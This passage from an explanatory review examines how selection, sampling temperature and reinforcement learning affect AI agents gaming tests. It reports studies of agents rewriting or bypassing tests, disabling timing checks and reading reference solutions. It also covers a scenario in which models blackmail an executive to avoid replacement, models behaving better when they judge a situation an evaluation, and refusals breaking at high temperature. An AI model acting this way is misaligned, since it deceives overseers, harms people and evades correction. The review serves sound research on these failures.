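The main objection to this measure is that it also counts honest but incomplete work. Zhao and colleagues describe any positive gap as gaming, but when they inspected the programs, they found that deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent had written separate code for each feature, with no shared structure to connect the features. One such database program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones, and the researchers say the agent was not deliberately gaming the tests. Weaker models also had larger gaps, as one would expect if many of the failures came from a lack of skill.

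Another of their examples strengthens the objection. Claude had written a C compiler under human supervision, using a different and much larger set of tests. Nobody had optimised the compiler for the SpecBench tests, yet it still showed a gap of 14.5 points, passing 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nearly all of its failures came from accepting invalid programs, which its original tests had never checked for.

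In *EvilGenie*, the reward-hacking benchmark introduced earlier, held-out tests sometimes flagged honest work and missed bad work. Gabor and colleagues reviewed 14 solutions that passed every visible test but failed at least one held-out test. Seven clearly gamed the tests, three were partial rules, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three other partial rules passed both sets of tests. Three solutions with hard-coded answers failed even the visible tests, so a search for suspicious passes would not have found them.

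A gap of zero doesn't prove honesty either, because a program that does nothing fails both sets of tests equally. The gap is therefore a better measure of how far a builder can trust the visible score than of how often an agent cheats. A database that fails on ordinary queries is a problem for users whatever the cause, but the builder needs to know the cause to choose a remedy. An instruction not to cheat might stop an agent from building a lookup table, but it won't help an agent that can't design a database.

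### Choosing an action at every turn

Selection can also happen within an attempt, before each command runs. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had one model, the generator, propose *n* possible commands at every turn, and a second model, the selector, choose one. Only the chosen command ran. When whole attempts are drawn instead, every attempt runs, so a harmful command can do damage even if the builder later discards the result.

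The experiment used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, such as repairing software or setting up a web server. The generators were the open models K2-Horizon-375B and Qwen3.6-35B, and the selectors were the stronger models Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Each combination attempted every task four times. A separate judge, which could read the tests, the reference solution and the full record of commands, then examined all 2,300 passing attempts for gaming. The table combines the results for the two selectors.

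| Generator | Candidates per turn | Attempts that passed | Passing attempts judged to be gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon-375B | 1 | 73.3% | 2 of 261 |
| | 4 | 77.9% | 4 of 555 |
| | 8 | 76.7% | 3 of 546 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 1 | 47.5% | 2 of 169 |
| | 4 | 52.8% | 5 of 376 |
| | 8 | 55.2% | 1 of 393 |

Pass rates rose by 3 to 8 percentage points, and only 17 of the 2,300 passing attempts were gaming. The gaming rate was 0.9% without selection, 1.0% with four candidates and 0.4% with eight. If choosing among eight candidates had made gaming eight times as common, it would have produced about 70 cases instead of 4.

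The counts are too small to rule out a more modest change. Even assuming independent attempts, the results with eight candidates are compatible with anything from a large fall to an increase of about two and a half times. That assumption doesn't hold, since 11 of the 17 cases came from four tasks. The judge was also from the same model family as one of the selectors, so it may have missed some of the same problems as that selector.

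Bhandari and colleagues describe several of the exploits. On one task, the program crashed while shutting down, and the agent made it exit early so that the memory check detected no problem. On another, an agent asked to recreate an image reverse-engineered a compiled copy of the reference program to recover the exact scene. In three cases, the agent downloaded a newer version of the software it was meant to repair and copied the fix.

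In one of 1,870 passing attempts with selection, the selector itself chose the shortcut. The task was ambiguous, and at turn 21 the selector picked a command that tried to reach the benchmark's public code, reasoning that the code probably defined the expected answer. Over the following turns, it kept picking commands that downloaded the code and read the reference solution. This case shows that a selector choosing commands for progress can favor an exploit.

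A second check looked for 28 kinds of bad behaviour, including risky actions taken without explicit approval, in 360 attempts at 36 of the harder tasks. Without selection, the judge found such actions in 3% of K2-Horizon's attempts and 10% of Qwen's. With selection, the rate was one percentage point higher for K2-Horizon and seven points lower for Qwen, and neither change was statistically significant. The figures without selection come from only 36 attempts per model, so the check could have missed a sizeable effect.

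With selection, attempts also took 41% to 51% fewer turns on average for K2-Horizon and 38% to 48% fewer for Qwen, mainly because the selector avoided repeated and unproductive commands. Fewer turns mean fewer chances to take a bad action, which may have offset some of the effect of selection. Selection required 3.6 to 8.7 times as many generated tokens.

### Why the two studies reached different results

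The systems in these studies selected for different things. In SpecBench, the AIDE and Autoresearch systems kept the version with the highest visible test score, so a lookup table that passed the tests ranked above an honest program that failed some. Bhandari and colleagues' selector read the task and the record so far, and was instructed to choose the command most likely to make "correct, genuine progress". It could read the output of any tests the agent had run, but it was never given a score from the final tests, and a command that only improved a score had no automatic advantage.

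Gaming was also rare to begin with on Terminal-Bench, so the selector probably had few exploits to choose from. But *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) audited 1,968 tasks from five terminal-agent benchmarks and found that leading models could exploit 323 of them, or 16%, given only the task description. If Terminal-Bench 2.1 is similar, the agents left many opportunities for gaming unused.

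The two measures also count different things. The database program with a 65-point gap contained no cheating, so Bhandari and colleagues' judge would probably have passed it. That judge would flag an agent that copied a published fix as gaming, but SpecBench would show no gap, because the copied fix works. Selection could therefore make the visible score less trustworthy without changing the number of cheating attempts.

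Neither study compared a selector that sees test scores with one that doesn't on the same tasks. The selector's instructions are a plausible but unproven reason for the low gaming rate, because the studies also differed in their agents, tasks and search length.

### How often agents cheat without selection

How often agents game tests varies greatly with the task. Gabor and colleagues gave three commercial coding agents 154 hard programming-contest problems and tests that the agents could read and edit. The tests were sound for 145 of the problems. The other nine problems were ambiguous, usually because the tests accepted only one of several valid answers. On some of those nine, an agent could hardly pass without hard-coding the answers or changing the tests.

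| Agent | Gaming on clear problems | Partial rules on clear problems | Gaming on ambiguous problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5) | 0.7% | 0.7% | 4 of 9 |
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) | 2.1% | 20.7% | 3 of 9 |
| Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.7% | 0% | 2 of 9 |

Nine problems are too few to estimate a precise rate, but the difference is large for every agent. If no honest solution can pass, sampling more attempts would mostly produce exploits, as with the hard bugs in the earlier example.

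METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, also found that gaming rates differed widely between sets of tasks. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, June 2025) reports that an early version of OpenAI's o3 gamed 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, one of METR's sets of tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, gaming was more than 43 times as common, which implies a rate of about 30%. The model gamed every run on one RE-Bench task. Newer models have since replaced o3.

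METR suggests that o3 cheated more on RE-Bench because it could see the whole scoring function there, which made the function easier to bypass and may have prompted the attempt. The tasks may also have been harder, and the software around the model was different. In one task, o3 had to write a fast kernel. Its code found the correct answer that the scoring program had already computed, returned it, and disabled the measurement of the real running time.

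Many attempts at gaming failed. METR found far more of them when it read every run of a task than when it looked only at unusually high scores. Studies that examine only successful attempts, such as the one by Bhandari and colleagues, therefore miss some of the behaviour. Failed attempts matter because an agent that tries to change its tests and fails may succeed on another machine.

Instructions made little difference to o3. METR ran one task 20 times with each of several prompts and counted how often the model's first response contained a plan to game the score. According to figures in MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), this happened in 16 of 20 runs with the original prompt and 19 of 20 when the prompt asked for only the methods that the designer had probably intended, a difference that could easily be chance. When METR told the model that its work would help scientists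 and have real consequences, it still gamed 14 of 20 attempts. METR notes that the model may have recognised the scenario as artificial.

Specification gaming also occurs outside coding. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) uses eight settings, five of which involve no coding. In one of the other three, a data-entry task, the agent has to summarise several articles, but one file is empty. The checking program tests only whether every answer exists and has the right format, so an agent can pass by inventing a summary. In a sales setting, the agent can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In a customer-service setting, it can improve its rating by sending the feedback link to friendly customers more often than to angry ones.

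All the leading models tested gamed the task at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. Such rankings depend on the tasks. Gabor and colleagues, for example, found that Claude Sonnet 3.7 gamed clear programming problems unusually often.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In every pair, the later model gamed more often than the earlier one, by 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Some of the increase may reflect greater ability, since the earlier models often couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to game them.

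Prompts had more effect here than in METR's test. When the prompt told the models to skip a task they couldn't complete, the rate of invented summaries fell below 3% for every model except Grok 4, where it fell to 7%. A specific instruction not to record invalid sales almost eliminated the problem in the sales setting. Instructions worked less well for code with a faulty test. Specific instructions also work only against exploits the builder has thought of in advance.

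### Temperature and reasoning effort

None of these studies reports how gaming changed with temperature. Bhandari and colleagues kept the temperature at 1.0 and top-p at 0.95 throughout. Sakana AI's search used temperature sampling to vary its proposals, but the published results don't compare exploits at different temperatures. Comparing results across the studies can't isolate the effect of temperature either, because their models, tasks and definitions of gaming also differ.

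Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues varied reasoning effort, which controls how much a model writes to itself before it acts. They had no firm expectation about the result. More reasoning might lead models to reconsider if they game tasks on impulse, or help them find the exploit if they plan it.

All six models gamed more often at high reasoning effort than at low, although the error bars overlapped for three of them. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's models. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and the two Claude models, low effort meant 2,480 reasoning tokens and high effort 16,000. The other models used their built-in low and high settings.

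The Claude models' gaming rates were at least as high with reasoning off as at any other reasoning setting. The effect of more reasoning also depended on the task. With more reasoning, the Claude models recorded fewer invalid sales, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded more, and every model had at least one task where more reasoning reduced gaming. A builder who wants to use reasoning effort as a safety setting would therefore have to test it on their own model and tasks.

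## Whether a lower temperature reduces risky actions

The studies of test gaming didn't vary the temperature, so the evidence on whether a lower temperature makes a model safer comes from other research, mostly on chat. Researchers send a model harmful requests at several temperatures and count how many it helps with. The model doesn't run commands or change files in these experiments, but the results still bear on agents. A lower temperature can make a model more or less likely to refuse a request, or to leave a test alone, depending on which option was already more likely.

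### When unsafe answers are rare

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) ran one of the more detailed temperature sweeps in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*. They tested a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, an open model, on 436 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench and 1,200 from AILuminate, with top-p at 0.9 and one answer per request. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled every answer safe or unsafe. For comparison, SORRY-Bench's own judge, a small model trained to recognise whether an answer helps with the request, also scored the SORRY-Bench answers, and Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, scored the AILuminate answers.

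| Temperature | SORRY-Bench: unsafe (Claude) | SORRY-Bench: fulfilled (own judge) | AILuminate: unsafe (Claude) | AILuminate: unsafe (Llama Guard 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.9% | 14.7% | 5.4% | 1.4% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 12.6% | 5.4% | 1.4% |
| 0.7 | 3.0% | 12.2% | 5.2% | 1.4% |
| 1 | 3.4% | 15.6% | 6.0% | 2.0% |
| 1.3 | 8.3% | 5.7% | 14.1% | 4.2% |
| 1.6 | 5.7% | 0.0% | 11.2% | 7.5% |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 made no clear difference. Latif and colleagues ran the greedy setting (temperature 0) twice, and Claude's unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench was 3.9% in one run and 3.0% in the other, so a difference of about one percentage point between settings means little. Switching from top-p to top-k or min-p at temperature 1 also changed that rate by less than a percentage point.

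This is surprising because lowering the temperature should work well against a 3.4% risk. If every request had carried that risk at temperature 1, in a simple choice between helping and refusing, the rate under the log-odds rule would be about 0.1% at temperature 0.5 and zero under greedy decoding. Instead, greedy decoding produced 17 unsafe answers out of 436. The model favoured the unsafe answer on those requests, so lowering the temperature couldn't remove it. The most likely explanation is that the unsafe answers are concentrated on a few requests that the model usually gets wrong, as in the earlier example of the agent that cheats on one task in forty.

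Above temperature 1, the two judges' ratings diverge. Between 1 and 1.3, the share of answers that Claude rated unsafe more than doubled on both sets, while the share that SORRY-Bench's judge rated helpful fell by almost two thirds. At 1.6 the helpful share was zero, which Latif and colleagues attribute to degenerate text. Both judges may be right, because a half-garbled answer can contain harmful material and still be of little use. For this model, the results support avoiding temperatures above 1, but going below 1 had no measurable benefit.

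High temperatures could do harm by breaking down refusals or by turning harmless answers into harmful ones. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* reports that about 8% of refusals broke down at temperature 2. When a model had given a harmless answer under greedy decoding, only 0.7% to 1.4% of samples were harmful, depending on the model. Most of the danger therefore comes from refusals breaking down, and people can exploit this by raising the temperature to get around a model's safeguards.

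The paper's remedy is to use greedy decoding only for the decision to refuse:

1. Start writing an answer with greedy decoding and compare its first few tokens with a list of known refusal openings.
2. If the opening still matches, carry on with greedy decoding and return the refusal.
3. If it stops matching, throw the draft away and sample a fresh answer at the high temperature.

At temperature 2, this method raised the share of surviving refusals to 98.3% across the seven models. It typically added 2% to 4% to the response time for other requests. It can't help with a request that the model already answers harmfully under greedy decoding. It would also be hard to apply to tampering, because an agent may issue hundreds of harmless commands first, and the command that edits a test may look like any other edit.

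### When unsafe answers are common

Two other chat studies also associate higher temperatures with less safety, but unsafe answers were common in both. In *SafeChain*, the DeepSeek reasoning models with 7 and 8 billion parameters gave safe answers to fewer than half of the requests in StrongReject, a collection of requests that break usage policies. If unsafe answers were the most likely ones on most requests, raising the temperature should have made them less common.

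The score's fall from 30% to below 20% may be partly due to how it is calculated. It counts a request as safe only if all of several sampled answers, normally five, are safe. Like pass^k, it can therefore fall as the temperature rises even if the average answer is no worse, as in the earlier example of two kinds of bug.

*SafeChain* also plots the safety of single answers and concludes that safety generally degrades as temperature rises. Its main results, which cover 12 reasoning models on two sets of requests, are more mixed. Each model was tested under greedy decoding and with its usual sampling settings, mostly at temperatures of 0.6 to 1. In 16 of the 24 comparisons, the average sampled answer was safer than the greedy one. The full DeepSeek-R1, for example, was safe on 84.7% of StrongReject requests under greedy decoding and 93.7% when sampled at temperature 1. The comparison is rough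 because the greedy runs used the full sets of requests and the sampled runs used small subsets, but it doesn't support the idea that greedy decoding is the safest setting.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) compared greedy decoding with temperature 0.7 in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on ordinary, harmless questions and answers, repeating each training run with five random seeds. This fine-tuning alone made the models comply with many more of the unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench. In the most variable case, a fine-tuned Llama model fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests at temperature 0.7, depending only on the training seed.

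In every configuration, the Llama models fulfilled more harmful requests on average at a temperature of 0.7 than under greedy decoding. But the ranges for the five seeds overlapped so much that a researcher who trained only one model might have found the opposite. Temperature had no discernible effect on the Mistral models.

The Llama result may still fit the log-odds rule, because requests differ and a higher temperature may change the model's refusals more often than its harmful answers. If all requests were alike, a higher temperature should bring a 75% rate of helping with harmful requests down towards 50%. Suppose instead that requests vary, and that the model helps with 75% of them under greedy decoding. If at temperature 0.7 it still helps with 98% of those, and also with 20% of the ones it had refused, the total rises to 78.5%.

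Refusals also tend to start with the same words, which favors them at low temperatures. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* reports that one Qwen model, using greedy decoding, refused 91 harmful requests in one benchmark and began 87 of those refusals with "I'm sorry, but I". Helpful answers can begin in many ways. Suppose that at temperature 1 the usual refusal opening has a probability of 30% and ten helpful openings have 7% each, so the model helps 70% of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the chance of that refusal to 65%, and greedy decoding makes it certain.

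Neither study tested this explanation. If it is right, lowering the temperature makes a model more likely to produce whichever behaviour it expresses in one standard way. That behaviour is often refusal in chat but may be the exploit in code, so results from chat are a poor guide to coding agents.

### A model trained into one exploit

The earlier figures of 85.0% and 96.3% come from Countdown-Code, a task in which cheating is easy to do and easy to detect. Khalifa and colleagues based it on a puzzle in which the player combines the given numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. For example, given 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 22, the answer is 3 × 5 + 7.

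The model receives two Python files and can change both. One holds the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and the other holds the test. The model can solve the puzzle by filling in the blank, or it can cheat by rewriting the test so that it always passes, or by changing the target to 15 and submitting 3 + 5 + 7. Because the original puzzle is simple arithmetic, Khalifa and colleagues could check every answer exactly. They counted a response as cheating if the test passed but the answer did not solve the original puzzle.

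The training data came from OpenAI's o4-mini, which wrote about 16,000 example solutions and occasionally cheated when it couldn't find an answer. Khalifa and colleagues kept every example that passed its test, as is common practice, including the successful cheats. Fewer than 200 of the 15,599 remaining examples, about 1.2%, were cheats.

They then trained the models by reinforcement learning on 4,000 new puzzles, with a reward for passing the test and a small one for correct formatting. Of eight models that went straight into this stage, only two learned to cheat. When the others were first trained on o4-mini's examples, they still almost never cheated at the start of reinforcement learning, but several began to within 100 training steps. At its peak, Qwen2.5-7B cheated on 80% to 90% of puzzles. Llama 3.1-8B did not start cheating, despite being trained on the same examples.

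Removing the exploits from the examples kept Qwen2.5-7B's cheating rate near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model ended up solving about 78% of the puzzles honestly. With the exploits left in, it also cheated more on other tasks. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, a monitor judged 3% of its passing solutions to be cheating before any of this training and 38% afterwards.

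Khalifa and colleagues tested two of the models that had learned to cheat at two temperatures:

| Model | Training | Usual exploit | Greedy decoding | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Examples including exploits, then reinforcement learning | Makes the test always pass | 96.3% | 85.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Reinforcement learning only | Changes the target | 60.7% | 60.0% |

Lowering the temperature made the larger model cheat more often, as the log-odds rule predicts for a behaviour that is already the most likely one. If all the puzzles had been alike, greedy decoding would have raised the cheating rate to 100%. The rate reached 96.3%, so the greedy response was not a successful cheat on about 4% of puzzles. For the remaining puzzles, the average chance of cheating at temperature 1 works out to between 84% and 88%.

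Khalifa and colleagues interpret the difference between the two models as mode collapse, in which training concentrates a model's probability on a single response. They suggest that learning from examples before reinforcement learning causes this collapse, and that reinforcement learning alone leaves the model's outputs more varied.

The larger model's exploits were certainly stereotyped, since almost all of them removed the check from the test file. But the temperature results don't support the rest of the interpretation. A model that had fully collapsed onto one response would give it at both temperatures. The larger model still did something else 15% of the time, and its cheating rate changed more with temperature than the smaller model's, which barely moved.

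The smaller model's stable rate means that its choice to cheat must have depended largely on the puzzle. If it had a 60% chance of cheating on every puzzle, greedy decoding would have made it cheat on all of them. It might always cheat on 60% of puzzles and never on the rest, or it might cheat 90% of the time on 60% of them and 15% of the time on the others. Both patterns give a 60% rate at either temperature, and only sampling each puzzle repeatedly could distinguish them.

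The exploits suggest a reason. The larger model's exploit works on any puzzle, but the smaller model changed the target to match an expression it could compute, which is only useful when it can't reach the real target. The smaller model's cheating rate may therefore mostly reflect how many puzzles it found too hard, which temperature would do little to change.

The comparison also can't show that the examples caused the difference, because the models differ in size as well as training. The count includes only successful cheats, so some of the 15% of responses that didn't count as cheating at temperature 1 may have been failed attempts to cheat or ordinary mistakes. A higher temperature may therefore have made the larger model less competent without making it more honest.

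### Insecure code

A coding agent can also do harm without cheating, by writing code that an attacker could exploit. In *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?*, Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) studied how the wording of a request affects this risk. They wrote 165 programming tasks in areas where security mistakes are common, and worded each task at four levels of clarity, from a precise specification to a vague and partly contradictory one. None of the prompts mentioned security.

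Vague prompts led to insecure code much more often. Across ten models, the share of working solutions with faulty access control rose from 13.6% with the clearest prompts to 49.8% with the vaguest. The share that handled errors and unusual conditions poorly rose from 23.1% to 58.6%.

Wang and colleagues then repeated the test with GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B at several temperatures. Temperature changed the vulnerability rates, but vaguer prompts led to more vulnerable code at every temperature tested. They counted only solutions that worked, so garbled code at high temperatures couldn't be counted as safe, which is an advantage over counting harmful answers in chat.

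Their explanation is that a model with unclear instructions takes the most direct route, which is often the least secure one. This resembles the cases where a bad action is already the most likely one. For example, the simplest way to search a database for a name a user typed is to paste the name straight into the database command, which lets an attacker type in a command of their own. Flaws of this general type appeared in about 31% of solutions with the clearest prompts and about the same share with the vaguest. If the insecure method is a model's usual one, lowering the temperature will make the model use it more consistently.

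Asking the model to review its own code as a security expert worked better for these flaws, cutting them from 31.3% to 14.6% with the clearest prompts. But errors in handling unusual conditions rose from 23.1% to 28.6% with the same prompts. The experiments covered only single functions, so they don't show how such mistakes build up when an agent edits a whole project.

### Harmful actions by agents

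The most direct test would be to run a tool-using agent on the same tasks at several temperatures and count its harmful actions. Very few such experiments exist. Roush and colleagues varied the temperature but counted solved issues rather than harmful actions. Bhandari and colleagues looked for risky actions, but at only one temperature. Khalifa and colleagues compared two temperatures, but their models rewrote files in a single response, without running commands or reacting to the results.

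The best-known measurements of harmful choices by agents come from a 2025 Anthropic study. It placed 16 models in the role of Alex, an agent that could read a fictional company's email and send messages without approval. Alex was instructed to serve American interests. It learned from the emails that the company was changing direction, that an executive called Kyle was about to replace it with a model that had different goals, and that Kyle was having an affair. Anthropic designed the scenario so that blackmail seemed the only way to prevent the replacement.

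Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of samples, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Some models used it much less often, including GPT-4o (15%) and Qwen3-235B (9%), and Llama 4 Maverick never did. When Anthropic removed both the conflict over goals and the threat of replacement, no model blackmailed anyone. Newer models have since replaced most of these, and the scenario was contrived, so the rates are weak evidence of how often a current agent would use blackmail in real work.

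These results are still useful for thinking about temperature because each rate comes from 100 samples of a single scenario, so the variation comes from sampling rather than a mixture of easy and hard tasks. Anthropic's post doesn't give the temperature, so the table's estimates for 0.5 are based on the log-odds rule and an assumed original temperature of 1. These estimates are rough because the models wrote out their reasoning before acting rather than deciding in a single token.

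| Model and scenario | Measured blackmail rate | Estimate at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, goal conflict and replacement | 96% | 99.8% |
| The same, with an instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage | 37% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, goal conflict and replacement | 79% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, replacement only | 25% | 10% |
| GPT-4o, goal conflict and replacement | 15% | 3% |

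On these estimates, lowering the temperature would make Claude Sonnet 4 more dangerous in one version of the scenario and less dangerous in the other. The best temperature therefore depends on the situation, which a builder may not foresee, so the builder can't choose a safe temperature for a model in general. The instruction had a larger effect than any plausible change of temperature. It cut Claude Opus 4's rate from 96% to 37%, whereas even an extremely high temperature could only lower the rate to about 50% in a choice between two actions.

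The models' written reasoning also makes it unlikely that most of the blackmail came from sampling an improbable token by chance. In many responses, the model weighed its options, acknowledged that blackmail was unethical and then chose it as the most effective plan. A lower temperature makes improbable errors rarer, but it wouldn't prevent a plan that the model reaches in most of its samples.

In a further experiment, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to decide first whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. Across 500 samples, the model stated that the situation was real in 21.4%, stated that it was an evaluation in 64.8%, and didn't commit itself in the rest. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the samples where it called the situation real, but in only 6.5% of those where it called the situation an evaluation. Anthropic warns that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what drives its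 behaviour.

If the stated conclusion does matter, a test at a low temperature could be misleading. Among the samples that reached a conclusion, the overall blackmail rate was about 19%. Suppose again that the temperature was 1, and treat the conclusion and the decision to blackmail as two separate choices. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 for both would raise the share of samples concluding that the situation was an evaluation from 75% to 90%, and the overall blackmail rate would fall to about 6%. Under greedy decoding, the overall rate would be zero. But at 0.5, the blackmail rate among samples that concluded the situation was real would rise from 55% to 60%.

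## How exploration in training decides which exploits are learned

Temperature only rescales the probabilities an agent learned in training, so the agent's builders also need to know how training makes an exploit likely. That depends partly on exploration, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model tries.

### How rollouts change a model

Training repeats a short cycle:

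1. The model attempts a batch of tasks, usually several times each, drawing its tokens at random at a chosen temperature.
2. A scorer grades each rollout.
3. The training program subtracts a baseline, such as the average grade, from each grade. The result is the rollout's advantage.
4. The program adjusts the model's weights so that tokens from rollouts with a positive advantage become more likely and tokens from the others less likely.
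5. It discards the rollouts and starts again with the updated model.

For a single choice at temperature 1, the average size of the adjustment has a simple form. If action $i$ has logit $u_i$, probability $p_i$ and reward $r_i$, and $\bar r$ is the average reward, then

$$\frac{\partial \bar r}{\partial u_i} = p_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

On average, training reinforces a rare action only slightly, and it doesn't reinforce an action that earns no more than the average reward. Suppose an agent properly repairs a bug 10% of the time and edits the test 1% of the time, and both earn full reward. Training then reinforces the repair ten times as strongly as the exploit. As repairs become common, the average reward approaches full reward, and reinforcement of the exploit shrinks toward zero. On a harder bug, where the agent still edits the test 1% of the time but succeeds at a repair only 0.01% of the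 time, training reinforces the exploit a hundred times as strongly as the repair.

In this simple model, training settles on whichever passing behaviour was more common at the start. Real models use the same weights for every task, so an exploit learned on hard bugs can spread to easy ones.

### Epsilon-greedy choice, softmax choice and entropy bonuses

Older reinforcement learning programs often keep a table with an estimated value for each action in each situation. Lecture notes from IIT Delhi define the epsilon-greedy rule as usually taking the action with the highest estimated value, but picking one at random with probability ε. Softmax choice uses the temperature formula instead, with estimated values in place of logits.

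Epsilon-greedy and softmax treat bad actions differently. If three actions have estimated values of 10, 9 and −100, an epsilon-greedy program with ε = 0.1 takes the disastrous one 3.3% of the time. A softmax program at temperature 1 takes the second-best action 27% of the time and the disastrous one practically never. However, it avoids a disastrous action only if that action's estimated value is already low.

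With an entropy bonus, training maximises the average reward plus $c$ times the entropy $H$ of the model's choices, so it gives up some reward to keep those choices spread out. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes this as a widely used way to encourage exploration. For a single choice, the best probabilities are proportional to $e^{r_i/c}$, which is a softmax with the rewards $r_i$ as scores and $c$ as the temperature. The bonus keeps alternatives available but doesn't favour honest ones, so a repair and an exploit that both earn full marks end up equally likely.

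### Cliff walking

Cliff walking, an example from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, shows how exploration affects what an agent learns. In the version that *QnRL* (2026) describes, an agent crosses a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns, from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right. The ten squares between those corners are a cliff. The agent loses 1 point for an ordinary move and 100 points for stepping onto the cliff, which also sends it back to the start. The shortest route runs along the row just above the cliff and takes 13 moves, while routes one and two rows higher take 15 and 17.

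Two standard algorithms learn different routes. Both keep an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total future reward from taking action $a$ in square $s$. After a move that earns reward $r$ and leads to square $s'$, they shift the estimate towards a target:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + Q(s',a')$$

In Sarsa, $a'$ is the action the agent takes next, even when it is random. Q-learning assumes the agent will make the best move from then on. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, Q-learning therefore learns the short route along the cliff edge, and the agent keeps falling off while it explores. Sarsa learns a longer route farther from the cliff.

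Sarsa's route scores better on average as long as exploration continues. With ε = 0.1 and four possible directions, the agent has a 2.5% chance of stepping down from each of the ten squares above the cliff, so it has a 22% chance of falling per crossing and an expected loss of about 25 points. The detour loses two or four points. With ε = 0.3, the setting in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023), the chance of falling is about 54%.

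If exploration stops, the route along the edge becomes the better one. Researchers often train a Q-learning agent with random moves and then stop them, or gradually reduce ε to zero.

Training a language model on its own rollouts resembles Sarsa in this respect, because the score depends on what the model actually did, including the effects of random sampling. Training at temperature 1 therefore somewhat discourages approaches where one bad token ruins the attempt. But Sarsa learns to stay away from the edge only because it loses 100 points for falling. If a coding agent deletes a user's files while getting a test to pass and loses no points for it, training does not discourage the deletion.

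### Training can only reward what the model samples

Suppose an agent edits the test in 0.1% of rollouts. The chance that a batch of 1,024 rollouts contains at least one such edit is

$$1 - 0.999^{1024} \approx 64\%$$

If the rate stays the same, there is a more than 99% chance that five batches will contain at least one example of the edit. When the edit earns full marks and most other rollouts fail, training raises its probability. Later batches then contain more examples of it, which raise its probability further.

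The rollout temperature changes how soon this begins. As in the earlier example of a long task, cooling from 1 to 0.5 cuts a 0.1% rate to about one in a million. Reaching the same 64% chance then takes about 1,000 batches, which could be longer than the whole training run. At temperature 1.5, a typical batch contains ten examples.

The AI company Prime Intellect measured how much longer a model takes to learn a rarer exploit. For *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), it trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model to write stories about an ancient forest, and gave extra reward for a particular word without telling the model. Each run rewarded a different word and lasted 100 steps.

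| Rewarded word | Share of stories containing it before training | Steps until half the stories contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 |

"Tuesday" had reached 47.7% by step 100 and was still rising. Prime Intellect concludes that no level of rarity is safe. The starting rates for the rarest words are rough, since they match counts of one, two and three in 640 stories. The conclusion also goes beyond the data for very rare exploits. An exploit that occurs once in a million rollouts would have only about a 1% chance of appearing in 100 batches of 128.

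Prime Intellect also varied the difficulty of the main task while rewarding the word "silver". When the model had to pass every check and almost never could, the word appeared in half the outputs after 38 steps. When it only had to pass the easiest check, which it always did, this took 47 steps. With a moderately difficult task, where the model could steadily improve, it took 77 steps. The formula for a single choice suggests that this is because, when every rollout gets the same score on the main task, only the extra reward separates them.

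### Comparing rollouts in groups

Many recent experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which generates a group of rollouts for the same task and compares them with each other. The advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover the group. Suppose one of 16 rollouts edits the test and passes. If the other 15 fail, its advantage is 3.9. If eight of the others make honest repairs, its advantage falls to 0.9. If all 16 pass, every advantage is zero. An exploit therefore gets its strongest push on tasks that the model can't solve honestly.

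Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, ran GRPO 325 times on LeetCode programming problems with two small Qwen3 models. In most runs, the model could pass by writing its own version of the function that ran the tests. To measure when exploits became common, they recorded the first training step at which at least half the rollouts gamed the task.

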